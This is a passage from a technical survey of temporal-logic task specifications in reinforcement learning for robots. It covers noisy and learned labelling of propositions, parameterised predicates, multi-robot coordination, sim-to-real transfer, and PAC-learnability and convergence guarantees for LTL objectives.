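Parac and colleagues also don't assume that the reward machine is given. Their method, Prob-IRM, records the probability of each proposition at every step of an episode, then uses these probabilities to sample ten traces in which each proposition is either true or false. If a report of coffee has a probability of 0.65, about six or seven of the ten traces will contain coffee at that step. A logic-learning program then searches for a machine that explains these traces. The search penalizes each unexplained trace and each additional rule, so it can ignore a rare trace that only a complicated machine would explain. When the agent's beliefs at the end of episodes disagree too much with the actual outcomes, the method learns a new machine and retrains the policy from scratch.

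The researchers tested sensors with a "confidence" of 100%, 90% or 80%, which is the probability that a proposition is true when the sensor reports it. The 80% setting is less noisy than it sounds, because if the agent is equally likely to be in any of the 108 cells, a coffee sensor must be right about 99.5% of the time to reach 80% confidence.

In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first thing the agent needed was noisy, or the sensors for the first two things when their order didn't matter. Prob-IRM performed about as well as an agent with a handcrafted machine on two delivery tasks and on three tasks with moving coloured balls. It also learned to visit four locations in order at 100% and 90% confidence, but did worse at 80% because of one difficult set of maps. A similar method that treats every label as correct did well on most tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with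 noisy ones.

At 80% confidence, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, but they began to struggle with four and did far worse with five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a successful episode without any labelling errors falls exponentially with the length of the task.

When all the relevant sensors were noisy in the coffee task, the learned machine outperformed the handcrafted one. The handcrafted machine has a shortcut to success for a place that is both a coffee machine and an office. At every step, both sensors have a small chance of being wrong at once, and this probability builds up over the episode until the agent believes it has finished. It builds up more slowly with the learned machine. So a machine that is correct for perfect labels is not always the best one for noisy labels.

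A more realistic test replaced the artificial noise with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. Their average F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections and equal 1 for a perfect detector, ranged from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail. Prob-IRM and the agent given the handcrafted machine both failed to learn the task well, so having the right machine doesn't make up for detectors this poor.

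Prob-IRM still assumes a sensor for every proposition, known error rates, and certain knowledge of when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. It also learns one task at a time, and its machines may not transfer. If the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine, the simplest machine that fits the data includes only the office, so an agent using it in a building with another entrance would skip the coffee.

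### Learning the labels from rewards

Pannacci and colleagues train a policy for many formulas without giving it labels. A second network, the grounder, estimates the probability of every proposition from each image. The formula is then progressed using the most likely proposition.

The grounder learns from the rewards. Each training formula has a known automaton, and the method runs it on the grounder's probabilities to compute the probability of each automaton state and predict the reward. Suppose the robot in the running example visits green and then blue and earns a reward of 1. If the grounder gave green a probability of 0.7 and blue a probability of 1, the predicted probability of success is only 0.7. Training reduces this error by raising the probability of green for the image seen at green.

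One formula may not be enough to identify the symbols. If the task is to visit green and blue in either order, a grounder that swaps the two colours predicts every reward correctly. Adding "green, then blue" to the training tasks exposes the mistake. Earlier work on single tasks used extra rewards for partial progress to reduce such confusions, but Pannacci and colleagues found that training on many formulas made these extra rewards unnecessary.

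They trained on 10,000 formulas in each setting and also tested on more complex ones. The table gives average returns, where 1 means success and −1 means a violation. "True labels" is the same system with a perfect labelling function. The last column is the network that Kuo and colleagues assemble from the formula. This network also works without labels.

| Tasks | True labels | Learned grounder | Kuo and colleagues |
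|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, several sequences: training formulas | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Grid, several sequences: longer ones | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Grid, with avoidance: training formulas | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Grid, with avoidance: longer sequences | 0.75 | 0.77 | −0.02 |
| Plane, several sequences: training formulas | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Plane, several sequences: more of them | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
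| Plane, with avoidance: training formulas | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Learning the labels had almost no drawback on the grid, where the grounder became accurate within the first 5% of training. On the continuous plane, its accuracy passed 95% but stayed below 100% on the tasks without avoidance, because it is hard to tell from an image whether the robot is just inside or just outside a zone. Errors at the edge of a zone should do less harm than a false report far from it, since the robot is usually about to enter or has just left. The last row is weak evidence about grounding because the policy failed even with true labels.

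These results weaken the sceptic's objection but don't remove it. The agent no longer needs labels, but something still has to give it the right reward at the right moment during training. In the experiments, the simulator used the true labelling function to do this. For a real robot, a person could watch and say when the task was complete, which is easier than labelling every step but still a lot of work over a full training run. The method also assumes that exactly one proposition is true at a time, and the experiments used only propositions about the agent's location.

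### Learning the labels from examples

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, the agent gets no rewards from outside but starts with a fixed set of recorded trajectories in which every step is labelled. It trains a classifier for the propositions on these recordings. Given a new reward machine, it uses the classifier to track the machine's state and give itself rewards.

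A robot that explores at random may never lift a box, so it also needs guidance towards each proposition. For this, the agent learns two value functions per proposition from the recordings, one for making it true and one for making it false. As in the Boolean task algebra, it takes the larger value for "or" and the smaller for "and". It estimates the value of being in environment state s and machine state u as

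V(s, u) ≈ max [ V_φ(s) · (r + γ · v(u′)) ],

where the maximum runs over the arrows leaving u. V_φ(s) estimates how close the agent is to meeting the arrow's condition φ, r is the arrow's reward, and v(u′) is the value of the next machine state, computed from the machine alone. In the running example, if V_green is 0.5, v(q₁) is 1 and γ is 0.9, the arrow to q₁ is worth 0.45. The agent earns intermediate rewards as this estimate rises.

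The main test used a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. Li and colleagues recorded the data by steering the arm themselves, touching at most one box per recording. The agent still learned to pick up all three boxes in order. When the task was to hold up the red box for as long as possible, its average return was 1,538, compared with 736 in the best recording. It was less reliable at revealing and lifting a green box that might be in a closed drawer, with an average return of 0.61 out of 1. Without guidance towards individual propositions, the agent scored 0 on all three tasks.

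An agent that computes its own rewards can learn to exploit errors in them. Li and colleagues tested alternatives to their method, including one that predicted rewards for whole tasks directly, without separate propositions. On the robot arm, the policy trained this way earned high predicted rewards but almost none under the true labels. Learning propositions separately worked much better here, but a classifier can also be wrong in rare situations, and reinforcement learning may steer the agent towards those situations if the errors increase its reward.

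The designer still has to provide the labelled recordings. In these experiments a handwritten function labelled them, but Li and colleagues suggest that human annotators could do this instead. Their agent also has to learn a new policy for every task, whereas Pannacci and colleagues' agent carries out new formulas immediately.

### What happens as propositions are added

Even with perfect labels, a larger vocabulary makes learning harder. Jackermeier and colleagues trained each method on the robot arm with increasing numbers of coloured spheres, but always tested it on the same tasks, which use only the first eight colours. Any drop in success therefore comes from training with more colours.

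GCRL-LTL and the version of GenZ-LTL with full observations had lost most of their success by 11 colours. StructLTL was the best method with full observations up to nine colours, then its success fell sharply. Only GenZ-LTL with reduced observations, which don't identify particular colours to the policy, was unaffected.

Jackermeier and colleagues mainly blame grounding, because the policy has to connect every new colour to the right part of an increasingly complicated observation. GCRL-LTL's results support this explanation. Its policy receives only the colour to reach, so it has just 11 goals to learn with 11 colours, but it still fails. For methods that look further ahead, the number of subgoal sequences also grows exponentially, which may add to StructLTL's decline.

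### Propositions with parameters

If "red", "orange" and "purple" are unrelated symbols in a list, an agent that learns two of them learns nothing about the third. In *PlatoLTL*, Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) replace such lists with predicates, which are statements with numbers to fill in. The predicate at(r, g, b) means "the robot is in a zone of this colour", where the three numbers give the amounts of red, green and blue. Purple is then at(0.5, 0, 0.5), and the agent can receive this instruction even if it has never trained on that exact shade.

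StructLTL learns one vector per proposition. PlatoLTL instead trains a small network for each predicate to turn the predicate's numbers into a vector, and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. Similar colours can then get similar vectors. Dividing the range of each number into ten bins instead would already require 1,000 separate vectors for a predicate with three numbers. Adding the numbers to the robot's observations would require the policy to learn which numbers belong to which part of the task.

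Cloete and colleagues tested PlatoLTL with StructLTL in four environments, using ten random seeds. The table shows the range of success rates across finite tasks.

| Environment | What the numbers specify | PlatoLTL's vectors alone | With added guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot among coloured zones | Colour | 94.9–99.7% | Little or no benefit |
| Grid world with radiation | Coordinates | 85.5–99.9% | Little or no benefit |
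| Two drones | Positions | Still improving when training ended | 84.4–96.2% |
| Robot arm with cubes | Position, orientation, cube colour | Near zero | 75.7–97.1% |

The alternatives generally did much worse. On one task, the four-legged robot succeeded 95% of the time with PlatoLTL's vectors but only 3% with one of the alternatives.

The guidance in the last column consists of intermediate rewards based on rough measures of progress, such as the distance from the gripper to a cube. A designer has to combine these measures with care. For example, if the arm's task is to hold a cube at a certain position, taking the smaller of the two measures, as Li and colleagues do for "and", draws the gripper to a point between the cube and the target. Cloete and colleagues therefore have the designer mark "holding the cube" as a condition that persists once achieved, so the guidance leads the arm to the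 cube first.

Each episode uses new random numbers, so the agent almost never gets exactly the same colour or position twice. This is good evidence that it can handle unseen values within the range it trained on. For example, the training colours cover the whole range of red, green and blue, so a new shade always lies among familiar ones. The random values are not evidence that the agent can handle positions outside the trained range or new predicates, such as "the zone is wet".

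### What a new symbol requires from the designer

Adding purple zones to a system that already handles green, blue and yellow ones takes more work with some methods than with others.

| Method | What the designer has to supply in general | What adding purple would take |
|---|---|---|
| Prob-IRM | A sensor for each proposition, its error rates, and reliable signals of success and failure | A purple sensor, then learning a new machine and policy |
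| Joint training of policy and grounder | Correct rewards for many training formulas | New formulas containing purple, their rewards, and retraining |
| Ground-Compose-Reinforce | Recordings with labels for every proposition | Labelled recordings of purple zones, updated classifiers and value functions, and a policy for each new task |
| GenZ-LTL with reduced observations | Separate readings of the same form for each proposition, and a way to merge them | A set of purple readings, but no training |
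| PlatoLTL | Predicates, a labelling rule for each, and sometimes measures of progress | Three numbers, but no training if the colour is within the trained range |

Purple is easy to add in the last two methods because the robots' sensors already provide the relevant information. GenZ-LTL's robot receives a separate set of distances for purple, and PlatoLTL's four-legged robot has a sensor that reports the colour of each zone as three numbers. Both methods also rely on exact labels from the simulator.

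PlatoLTL works in some cases where GenZ-LTL's reduction doesn't, because the reduction relies on merging readings and there is no meaningful way to merge the coordinates of two target positions. FORM's first-order conditions solve a different problem by letting the number of yellow checkpoints change without adding a new kind of proposition.

Cloete and colleagues name learned and uncertain labelling functions as a next step towards real robots. A classifier like the one in Ground-Compose-Reinforce could supply the labels for PlatoLTL's predicates, but the recordings would have to cover the full range of colours, positions and orientations.

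## Whether skills survive new robots, sensors and surroundings

"Reach green, avoid yellow" means the same for a wheeled robot as for a four-legged one, but the policy that carries it out is a neural network trained with one robot's sensors and motors. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists poor generalisation outside the training conditions among the well-known weaknesses of such networks. There is little direct evidence on whether temporal logic helps. Most scores so far come from policies tested in the environment where they trained, with new formulas or new random layouts. Automaton distillation transfers values between a grid and a continuous plane, but the student still has to train its own policy.

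### Harder environments are not changed environments

SpecRLBench varies the robot, the sensors and the surroundings. In ZoneEnv, the robot can be a point that turns and moves forwards or backwards, a car with two independently driven wheels, or the four-legged Ant. The robot detects zones with lidar (distance readings) or a forward-facing camera, and the zones can stay still or drift. In LetterWorld, the experimenter can limit how far the agent sees. For the robot arm, the formulas can restrict the gripper alone or the whole arm.

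In all these comparisons, Guo and colleagues found that success fell and violations rose from the point robot to the car to the Ant, from lidar to camera, from a full view to a limited one, from still zones to moving ones, and from the gripper alone to the gripper and arm. The agents had trained on formulas of the same kind, so unfamiliar instructions don't explain the decline.

Guo and colleagues do not report running a policy trained with one robot or sensor on another. Their results show how well each method learns a harder problem, not whether a learned skill still works after such a change. Even the point robot and the car could not simply swap policies, although both take two numbers as an action, because two equal positive numbers make the car drive straight ahead but make the point robot turn as it moves.

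Some of the decline may also come from limited training. Training time and network size were the same for every robot, so the Ant, which first has to learn to walk, got no more practice than the point robot. Guo and colleagues do not say whether the policies they tested among moving zones were also trained among them. Running a policy trained among still zones in moving ones would be a simple test of transfer, because its inputs and outputs would not need to change.

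### One robot's policy in a shared arena

SpecRLBench's multi-robot tests transfer policies to a new setting by training them on one robot and running them unchanged on two. A central coordinator divides the work between the robots by following the path with the fewest transitions through the joint automaton. The table shows the success rates for three kinds of task.

| Tasks | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL |
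|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: each robot visits its own zones | 80% | 63% | 60% |
| Cooperative: both must be in given zones at once | 69% | 51% | 44% |
| Mixed | 80% | 57% | 63% |

In the independent tasks, each robot makes two or three visits, about as many as in the familiar single-robot formulas. If each robot succeeded as often as it does alone, and independently of the other, both would succeed 96% of the time with GenZ-LTL, 71% with DeepLTL and 72% with GCRL-LTL. The measured rates are 8 to 16 percentage points lower, even though the simulation ignores collisions. Part of the gap may come from the coordinator, since Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the shortest path through the automaton may not be the best way to divide the work.

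Cooperative tasks mostly fail because time runs out, and only 1% to 4% of these episodes ended in a violation. The robots probably run out of time because they never learned to wait. During training, a robot received its next subgoal as soon as it entered a zone, so it had no reason to stay there. If both robots have to be in the blue zone at once, the first to arrive may leave before the other gets there. The problem is worse on endless tasks that require such meetings repeatedly. GenZ-LTL averaged 14 visits to accepting states on these tasks, compared with 55 on recurrence tasks for one robot.

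### Letting each robot see the others' tasks

A robot can wait for another to finish part of its work only if it can track the other's progress. The robots could communicate their progress, or each robot's policy could take the other robots' tasks as input.

*Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. In its main example, two agents collect numbered tokens in rooms whose doors open only while an agent stands on a matching button. One agent must reach token 6 and then 8, and the other must reach token 5 and then 6. An agent that knew only its own task would have no reason to stand on a button for its teammate. Each policy therefore receives all agents' current automata, encoded with the pretrained RAD embeddings from the group's earlier work. The method updates the automata after every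 step, and the agents act without exchanging messages.

The team earns a reward of 1 when every task is complete, which makes it hard for an agent to learn whether its own actions helped. Yalcinkaya and colleagues therefore add a second reward for each agent,

γ · Φ(next automata) − Φ(current automata),

where Φ is 1 if the agent has completed its own task and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, an agent gets 0.99 for finishing and −0.01 at each later step, so its total bonus shrinks the longer the team takes. They prove that, as γ approaches 1, policies that see only the updated automata can complete all the tasks as reliably as policies that remember the whole history.

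The agents learned to unlock doors and hold them open for each other. Removing the second reward made the policies worse, as did learning the encoding from scratch in games with four agents. The learned value functions can also be used to assign tasks to agents.

The agents can work without exchanging messages only because each one observes the whole environment and every automaton. Physical robots would need some way to share that information. The agents also train as a team, so the experiments show transfer to new tasks but don't show that a policy trained alone can join a team.

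### From a simulator to physical robots

In *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019) had a Jaco arm cook a hot dog and a Baxter robot serve it when a customer was present. They trained both policies in a simulator and ran them directly on the physical robots.

The logic supplied the reward, the safety limits and the order of the steps. The automaton for cooking has 22 states and 43 arrows. At each step, the reward measures how close the robot is to meeting the condition on whichever outgoing arrow is closest to being satisfied. Arrows into failure states become safety limits, which a separate filter enforces by changing the policy's chosen action as little as possible.

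Li and colleagues also add general facts to the formula, such as "the gripper cannot be both open and closed". In the automaton for grasping, this fact removes an arrow that leads straight from the start to success. The skill machine went wrong in the coffee-delivery test because of an impossible shortcut like this. Adding facts works only if the designer thinks of the relevant ones. In the experiments, such facts helped more with serving, whose automaton has more branches, than with cooking, which is mostly a fixed sequence.

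The move to hardware succeeded mainly because of what the policy outputs and how the objects were tracked, and logic had little to do with it. The policy outputs a path through space and ignores the robot's joints and dynamics. Li and colleagues say this is why the simulator and reality differ so little for their policy, and they acknowledge that performance depends on how closely the robot can follow the path. A motion-capture system tracked the plates, the grill and the ketchup, so the policy did not have to find them in camera images. An example run shows that the transfer can work, but not how often it does.

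The physical test of LTL-Transfer also included new formulas. Liu and colleagues trained skills in simulation on two tasks: go to desk A, but not before getting the book, and go to desk B, but not before getting the juice. Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, then used these skills to complete eight new tasks, such as delivering the book and then the juice to the same desk.

It correctly did not start two others. One required visiting the book, desk A, the juice and desk B in strict order, with no early visits. The book skill had learned to avoid desk A on the way to the book, but it had not been trained to avoid the juice or desk B.

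The logic determined which skill to use and when to refuse. The learned skills only selected which of 25 grid cells to move to next. Spot's built-in motion planners moved its body and gripper, and an object detector fine-tuned by the researchers found where to grasp. The same skills would probably work on any robot that can move between cells and pick up objects, because nothing in them depends on Spot's legs.

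### When friction, slopes or wind change

Policies that control motors more directly depend much more on the physics. A common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies properties such as friction during training so that the policy can't rely on their exact values.

*Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) combines this technique with rewards from signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measured quantities and time intervals. A formula in this logic has a numerical margin as well as a truth value. For example, if a robot may tilt by at most 20 degrees and its largest tilt in the last 30 steps was 15 degrees, the margin is 5 degrees. The reward combines such margins for safety, speed and footfall pattern, so that a simulated Barkour robot walks, trots or bounds depending on the commanded speed.

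All the rewards compared, learned and hand-written, used the same randomisation, so the differences in results come from the reward. A standard hand-written reward also reached 1.9 metres per second in every run, but the robot didn't bound. Only the researchers' formulas consistently produced the intended gait. The policy trained with them reached 2.0 metres per second in every run and 2.1 in 70% of runs, although training commands stopped at 1.9.

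Untrained terrain was harder, as these results from 20 trials each show.

| Terrain | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| 5° downhill slope | 17 |
| 5° uphill slope | 9 |
| Shallow stairs, going down | 11 |
| Shallow stairs, going up | 4 |

The formulas select a gait by speed alone, so they do not account for slopes or stairs. Atasever and colleagues do not report terrain results for the other rewards, so it is unclear whether the logic helped on such terrain. They worked entirely in simulation, so the results are not evidence of transfer to a physical robot.

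Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, moved their policies from simulation to a real cart that balances a pole and a real quadrotor drone. They train each policy with an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the network's weights and moves towards those that work better. They then test the policy on many random simulated scenarios. If it passes, they enlarge the range of starting states and train again.

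The tests measure total reward and check limits such as "the cart stays within 35 cm of the centre". LTL could express that limit with the operator G ("always"), but the method doesn't use an automaton, and the tests don't involve a sequence of subgoals.

The researchers also trained one version of each policy with random noise in its observations and actions. When the cart started 10 cm from its target, this version settled in 58 steps, compared with 770 for the version trained without noise and 953 for a conventional linear controller. When they pointed a powerful fan at the drone, the linear controller failed, but neither learned policy did.

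Policies from the first stage of training did worse, having passed the tests only for a small range of starting states. Without noise, the first-stage policy could not balance the pole, and neither first-stage drone policy completed its course in a detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger tested range is essential for transfer, but the first-stage policies had also trained for less time, which could equally explain their failures. The deep reinforcement learning policies all failed the tests, so the researchers did not try them on hardware. The experiments support training with noise and testing before deployment, but they provide no evidence about skills learned from temporal logic.

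### Cameras and pretrained models

A robot without motion capture usually has to find objects in camera images. *Logic-VLA* (2026) adds signal temporal logic to a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns images and an instruction into robot actions. The evaluation uses a simulated quadcopter in ten randomised, photorealistic warehouses, and partly tests whether the model can follow formulas absent from the last stage of training. The basic statements in these formulas concern only the quadcopter's coordinates, such as a limit on its height, so the model doesn't have to connect a new symbol to an unfamiliar object, which is the harder part of grounding.

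*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) uses data from physical robots to monitor behaviour, not to control it. Its monitor tracked the phases of manipulation tasks in DROID, a large collection of recorded demonstrations, much more reliably than Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model. A similar monitor might supply the labels that an automaton needs on a physical robot, but it would also have to detect a learned policy's mistakes, which may look quite different from anything in recorded demonstrations.

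## What can be guaranteed

Researchers often cite guarantees as a reason to use formal methods, but "guarantee" can refer to three different claims. One is that the automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. Another is that learning converges to the best policy for a task known in advance. The most ambitious is that a trained policy will satisfy a task it was not trained on.

Standard algorithms provably translate any LTL formula into an equivalent automaton. The main difficulty is the automaton's size. Hasanbeig and colleagues note that deterministic Rabin automata, a common type, can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Limit-deterministic Büchi automata stay exponential if the formula has no "until" inside an "always". The guarantee of equivalence applies only to sequences of labels. It assumes that the labels are correct and does not cover how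 the robot moves.

### Detecting a violation is not preventing it

Li and colleagues argue that the automaton strictly enforces the policy's behaviour when their composed skills are tested, so that "safety can be guaranteed if encoded in the specification". However, the automaton only reads the label of the state the robot has reached and determines which part of the policy acts next, without selecting or blocking actions.

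Suppose a robot is carrying out the running example, ¬yellow U (green ∧ (¬yellow U blue)). It is 5 cm from a yellow zone, and its policy picks an action that moves it 10 cm towards the zone. Before the move, the robot is outside all zones and the automaton is in q₀. After the move, the label is yellow and the automaton is in the failure state q₃. The automaton detects the violation correctly, but too late to prevent it.

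The policy therefore has to learn avoidance from its rewards, which provide little incentive for it. Once the designer has left the arrow to q₃ out of the reward, Li and colleagues' definition does not specify what happens when the robot enters yellow. If the designer ends the episode there, the robot loses only the rewards it could still have earned, so a short route with a small risk of entering yellow may have the highest value. Their language also excludes the "always" operator, so a designer cannot write "never enter yellow" directly.

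Results from other methods confirm that a correct automaton is not enough. Even with exact labels from the simulator, DeepLTL often broke the rules on SpecRLBench's endless tasks.

Preventing violations requires something that can change the action before the robot moves. Hasanbeig and colleagues describe a shield that replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. For a deterministic system, researchers compute the shield by solving a game in which the environment picks an input, the agent responds, and the agent wins if it visits only safe states. The shield has to keep running after training. A later version for random environments requires the agent to model the environment first. The safety filter on the robot arm that cooked hot dogs served a similar purpose.

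### Why "always stay safe" is hard to learn

Guarantees about learning usually follow a standard called probably approximately correct (PAC). An algorithm meets this standard for a formula if, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, some fixed number of samples N is enough to learn, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. N may grow with the number of states and actions and with 1/ε and 1/δ, but it must not depend on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know.

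*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that no algorithm meets this standard for most LTL formulas. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) independently proves the same result for safety formulas such as G safe ("always stay safe").

Whatever number of samples the designer fixes in advance, some failure rate is too small to detect reliably. Suppose one of the agent's actions fails once in 1,000 steps on average. Over 100 steps, it has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never failing. Yet an agent that repeats it forever is certain to fail eventually, so its chance of satisfying G safe is 0. Testing the action for 10,000 steps would almost certainly reveal the problem. But an action that fails once in 100,000 steps would still have about a 90% chance of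 passing that longer test, and an agent that repeats it forever is also certain to fail eventually.

Alur and colleagues turn this into a proof with two environments. In the first, repeating action 1 keeps the agent safe forever, while action 2 leads to a state where it will eventually fail. In the second, repeating action 1 eventually fails, while action 2 leads to permanent safety. Failures are so rare that, with probability at least 0.9, the algorithm sees none in either environment and so has the same data in both. But no policy is close to optimal in both. An algorithm that is right 90% of the time in each environment would have to use this data to choose a policy suited to the first at least 80% of the time and a policy suited to the second at least 80% of the time, which is impossible.

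The problem also affects F goal ("eventually reach the goal"). In an example from Yang and colleagues, the agent waits in a state with two actions. One leads to the goal with probability p and the other leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise, the agent stays where it is. Until it has left the state at least once, it cannot tell the actions apart. They prove that any PAC algorithm needs

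N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For 90% confidence, this means at least 1,609 samples if p is 1 in 1,000 and about 1.6 million if p is 1 in a million. When they ran existing algorithms on this example, the algorithms learned the right action given enough samples, but they needed more as p fell. Somebody who does not know p therefore cannot tell when to stop.

These results rule out a guarantee that holds in every environment, but they do not show that learning usually fails. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that existing algorithms work well in practice, and they suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible.

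### Which formulas escape the result

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H labels of any trace determine whether the formula holds. For example, green ∧ X green ("green now and at the next step") is finitary with H = 2.

Neither F green nor G ¬yellow is finitary, because no fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula holds. The running example is not finitary either, since the robot can wander outside the zones for any length of time before it succeeds or fails. A task that an agent can finish is therefore not necessarily finitary, and most of the formulas in the benchmarks are not finitary.

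Adding a deadline makes these specifications finitary. "Reach green within 1,000 steps" is PAC-learnable, and the episode limits in the benchmarks impose such deadlines. A deadline helps because it limits the harm from failures the agent has not noticed. An action that fails once in 10,000 steps lowers the chance of staying safe for 100 steps by only about 1 percentage point, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 can ignore it. The theorem's guarantee that finitary specifications are learnable still assumes finitely many states and actions and does not cover neural networks.

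Knowing more about the environment also helps. If a designer knows that every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 0.01, an agent that tries the action 459 times has at least a 99% chance of seeing any given outcome. Alur and colleagues list algorithms whose PAC guarantees rely on knowing such a minimum probability or knowing which transitions are possible. The minimum is hard to justify for a physical robot because designers usually know least about the rarest failures.

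### Certified learning

Hasanbeig and colleagues prove convergence in the limit, with no bound on the number of samples. Their automaton may have several accepting sets, and the agent has to keep visiting all of them. The agent earns a reward the first time it visits each set in a round, and a new round starts once it has visited them all.

If the environment has finitely many states, Q-learning provably converges to a policy with the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula. A separate calculation estimates this probability during learning, and the estimate is called a certificate. If no policy can satisfy the formula, the agent learns one that visits as many different accepting sets as possible.

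The proof assumes a suitably tuned discount factor γ. Suppose one route has a 90% chance of reaching a place where the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step forever. Another route always gets there but takes 20 steps longer. With γ = 0.9, the place is worth 10, so the risky route is worth 9 and the reliable one only 0.9²⁰ × 10 ≈ 1.2. The agent prefers the reliable route only if γ is above about 0.995.

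Hasanbeig and colleagues suggest discounting only at steps that earn a reward, so that the 20 extra steps don't lower the return. But the discount factor still needs tuning. Suppose the task is to keep visiting green without ever entering yellow. One action lets the agent visit green five times before it has to enter yellow, while another gives it a 30% chance of visiting green safely forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the five visits are worth about 4.1 and the 30% chance is worth 3, so the agent chooses the action that is certain to fail. With 0.99, the values are 4.9 and 30, so it chooses the 30% chance.

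Alur and colleagues find the same limitation in related reward schemes. These schemes preserve the best policy once a parameter is large enough, but the threshold depends on the unknown transition probabilities. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) classifies such schemes as proxies for LTL.

For continuous states, Hasanbeig and colleagues use a neural network and support the method only with experiments, so neither the convergence proof nor the certificate applies to a robot with continuous coordinates, such as the one in ZoneEnv.

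### Changing what "always" means

Another response is to choose an objective that is easier to learn. Geometric LTL, which Littman and others proposed in 2017, gives each temporal operator a random time limit. "Always safe" then means "safe until the time limit", which might have a 1% chance of arriving at each step. Discounted LTL similarly gives later events less weight. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 paper by Alur and others that gives a positive result for learning discounted LTL.

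The table shows the chance of success for an agent that keeps repeating one action.

| Chance of failure per step | Always safe | Safe for 100 steps | Safe until a random time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 90% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 0% | 37% | 50% |

Under the ordinary meaning of "always", the value drops from 100% to 0% as soon as any failure is possible. With a time limit it changes gradually, so a small error in the estimated failure rate causes only a small error in the value. However, a policy can score 99.9% with the limit and still be certain to violate the original formula. The designer has to choose a time limit that matches how long the robot will run.

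### Translating LTL into average reward

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original meaning of LTL and changes the return. The agent maximises its average reward per step over an infinite run instead of a discounted sum, so no finite delay affects the result.

An ordinary reward function is not enough for this. Suppose a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and then stays away has the same long-run average reward as a car that never visits, although only the first completes the task. Le and colleagues therefore use a reward machine that records every transition the agent has seen.

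The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows a loop that would satisfy the formula forever if there were no other transitions. The reward stops if the agent takes an action the loop doesn't prescribe. If the loop has a rare exit, an agent that keeps following the loop may not encounter the exit in 100 steps, but it almost surely will in an infinite run, and the machine then accounts for it.

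Researchers have proved that a policy's average reward never exceeds its probability of satisfying the formula, and that the highest achievable values of the two are equal. A policy within ε of the best average reward is therefore also within ε of the best satisfaction probability.

To find such a policy, their algorithm solves a series of discounted problems. Round k uses γ = 1 − 1/k and fails with probability at most 1/k². These bounds add up to about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round on every policy the algorithm returns is optimal. However, the impossibility results imply that nobody can tell when the algorithm has reached that round. Alur and colleagues had left open whether any algorithm converges for all LTL formulas without extra knowledge, and this algorithm does.

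The method requires finitely many, fully observed states, and the machine can be exponentially large. The three-cell corridor has only 12 pairs of cell and automaton state, two actions and no randomness, but that still makes 24 transitions to remember and up to 2²⁴ (about 17 million) different memories.

The translation is also poorly suited to transfer, because the machine reads the environment's own states and actions. Alur and colleagues prove that for G F green, no single machine that reads only labels gives the right average rewards in every environment. A designer who wants this guarantee must therefore build a new machine for each environment, losing the main advantage of a label-based automaton.

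### Guarantees for new tasks

The results so far each concern a single known formula. For new formulas, the proof in Skill Machines requires deterministic dynamics and conditions that are always achievable, and the bounds for lifelong composition can become uninformative when the dynamics are random.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues study policies that take an automaton as input. They consider finite tasks whose automata have at most n states and share a fixed set of labels. There are finitely many such automata, so the current one can be part of the environment's state. They prove that any PAC algorithm for ordinary discounted rewards then remains PAC for the whole family of tasks.

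This does not contradict the impossibility results, because the agent maximises discounted reward rather than the probability of satisfying the task. The two objectives can favour different policies, since discounting can make a short, risky route worth more than a long, safe one.

The theorem also does not establish zero-shot transfer. It limits the total number of steps on which the agent acts badly, and this limit grows with the number of automata. With five labels and ten automaton states, two of them final, there are up to 10⁴⁰ ways to arrange the transitions, although many of these describe the same task. An agent could therefore fail at every formula on its first attempt and still stay within such a limit.

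Their other main theorem concerns the encoder, which turns each automaton into a vector for the policy network. If two different tasks get the same vector, the policy cannot treat them differently. Yalcinkaya and colleagues therefore train the encoder to reproduce a distance between automata,

d(A, B) = max [ |r_A − r_B| + γ · d(A′, B′) ],

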